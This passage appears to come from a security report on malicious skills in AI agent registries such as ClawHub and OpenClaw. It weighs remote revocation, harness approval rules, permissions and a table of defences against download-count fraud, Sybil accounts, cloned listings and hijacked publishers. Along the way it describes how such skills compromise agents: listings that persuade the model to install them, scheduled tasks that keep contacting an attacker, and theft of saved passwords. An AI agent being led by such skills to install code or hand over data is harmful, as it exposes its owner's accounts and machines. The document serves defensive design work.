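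Taking a skill off the registry doesn't remove the copies that agents already have. ClawHub refuses downloads of plugin releases that moderators have quarantined or revoked. For installed skills, a ClawHub service returns the current security verdicts on up to 100 exact versions at a time. OpenClaw describes this as a way to show users the verdicts. An agent could also check the verdicts every day and suspend any skill that ClawHub now considers malicious.

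Automatic suspension would give the registry power over every machine that used it. A false positive, or an attacker with a moderator's account, could disable a legitimate skill everywhere within a day. Such mistakes would be easier to reverse if the registry suspended the skill without deleting it and let the owner overrule the decision. Even a correct suspension may come too late, because some early malicious skills on ClawHub set up a scheduled task on the user's computer that kept contacting the attacker after the user removed the skill.

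### Rules at the agent

An agent's owner can set rules that apply whatever the registry displays. Reid and colleagues describe the harness, the software that turns a model's output into actions and may require approval for some of them. A rule in the harness works even if a listing has persuaded the model.

OpenClaw warns users before they install from a community source but still lets them proceed, according to OpenClaw. A warning helps if a person sees it and has time to investigate. An agent working overnight should instead need approval to install. The harness could pause whenever the owner hasn't approved the publisher before, regardless of downloads, stars or any claim of popularity.

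Too many approval requests would defeat their purpose. Reid and colleagues include oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures that concern them. If a company runs 100 agents and each wants three new skills a week, someone has to answer 300 requests a week. Approving publishers instead of individual skills would cut that number sharply, but an attacker who stole an approved publisher's account could then reach all 100 agents without further approval.

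Clients can also use the registry's security information more strictly than the registry does. ClawHub's search can leave out skills marked as suspicious if the client requests it. For plugins, ClawHub reports whether a release is blocked, whether any check is unfinished and whether the result is out of date. OpenClaw tells clients to refuse blocked releases. An unattended agent could also refuse releases with unfinished checks or outdated results, though its owner would sometimes have to wait for a good plugin.

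Permissions limit the damage after all these checks have failed. The owner decides which files, accounts and web addresses a skill may use, and the software around the agent enforces those limits. A calendar skill with a million downloads would get the same access as one with none. If it tried to read saved passwords, the software would block it.

This rule would have stopped much of the theft in the cases described so far, but it can't stop a skill from misusing access that its job requires, as `postmark-mcp` did. A limit on recipients might have helped there, but it would also block some legitimate messages. Many agents would need changes before they could enforce such rules. Owners would have to set permissions for each kind of task, and skills that needed more access than the owners expected would stop working until someone reviewed them.

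### Which designs help against which attacks?

The table compares how the designs handle a bug in the counter, fake users, copies of a skill under many names, and the takeover of an honestly earned reputation.

| Design | Counter flaw | Sybil accounts | Cloned listings | Taken-over reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplicated counts | Helps if every route to the counter applies the check | Attacker needs more accounts or addresses | Little effect if the limit applies per skill | No effect |
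| Limits on groups of users | Helps if every route to the counter applies the limit | Strong against one network, weak against household connections | Helps if a group shares one limit across all listings | No effect |
| Popularity capped or removed in search | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Little effect, since copied text still matches | Small effect, since existing users remain exposed |
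| Ranking by tested performance | Fake downloads gain nothing | Fake users gain nothing | Needs grouping of near-identical skills | Helps little if the malicious version still works well |
| Staged exposure | Slows the spread | Slows the spread unless downloads earn the next step | Needs limits per owner and per family of copies | Helps only if changes restart the steps |
| Verified publishers and names | No effect | Little effect | Stops use of another's verified name but allows lookalikes | No effect if the thief controls the account |
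| Curated catalogues and allowlists | Strong, since a count can't secure entry | Strong, unless curators choose candidates by popularity | Strong if curators look for copies | Helps only if curators review updates |
| Reports and removal | Helps after discovery | Helps after discovery, but fake accounts can file false reports | Helps if moderators remove the whole family | Stops new installs but may leave existing copies running |
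| Approval and fixed permissions at the agent | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage to access the owner has already granted |
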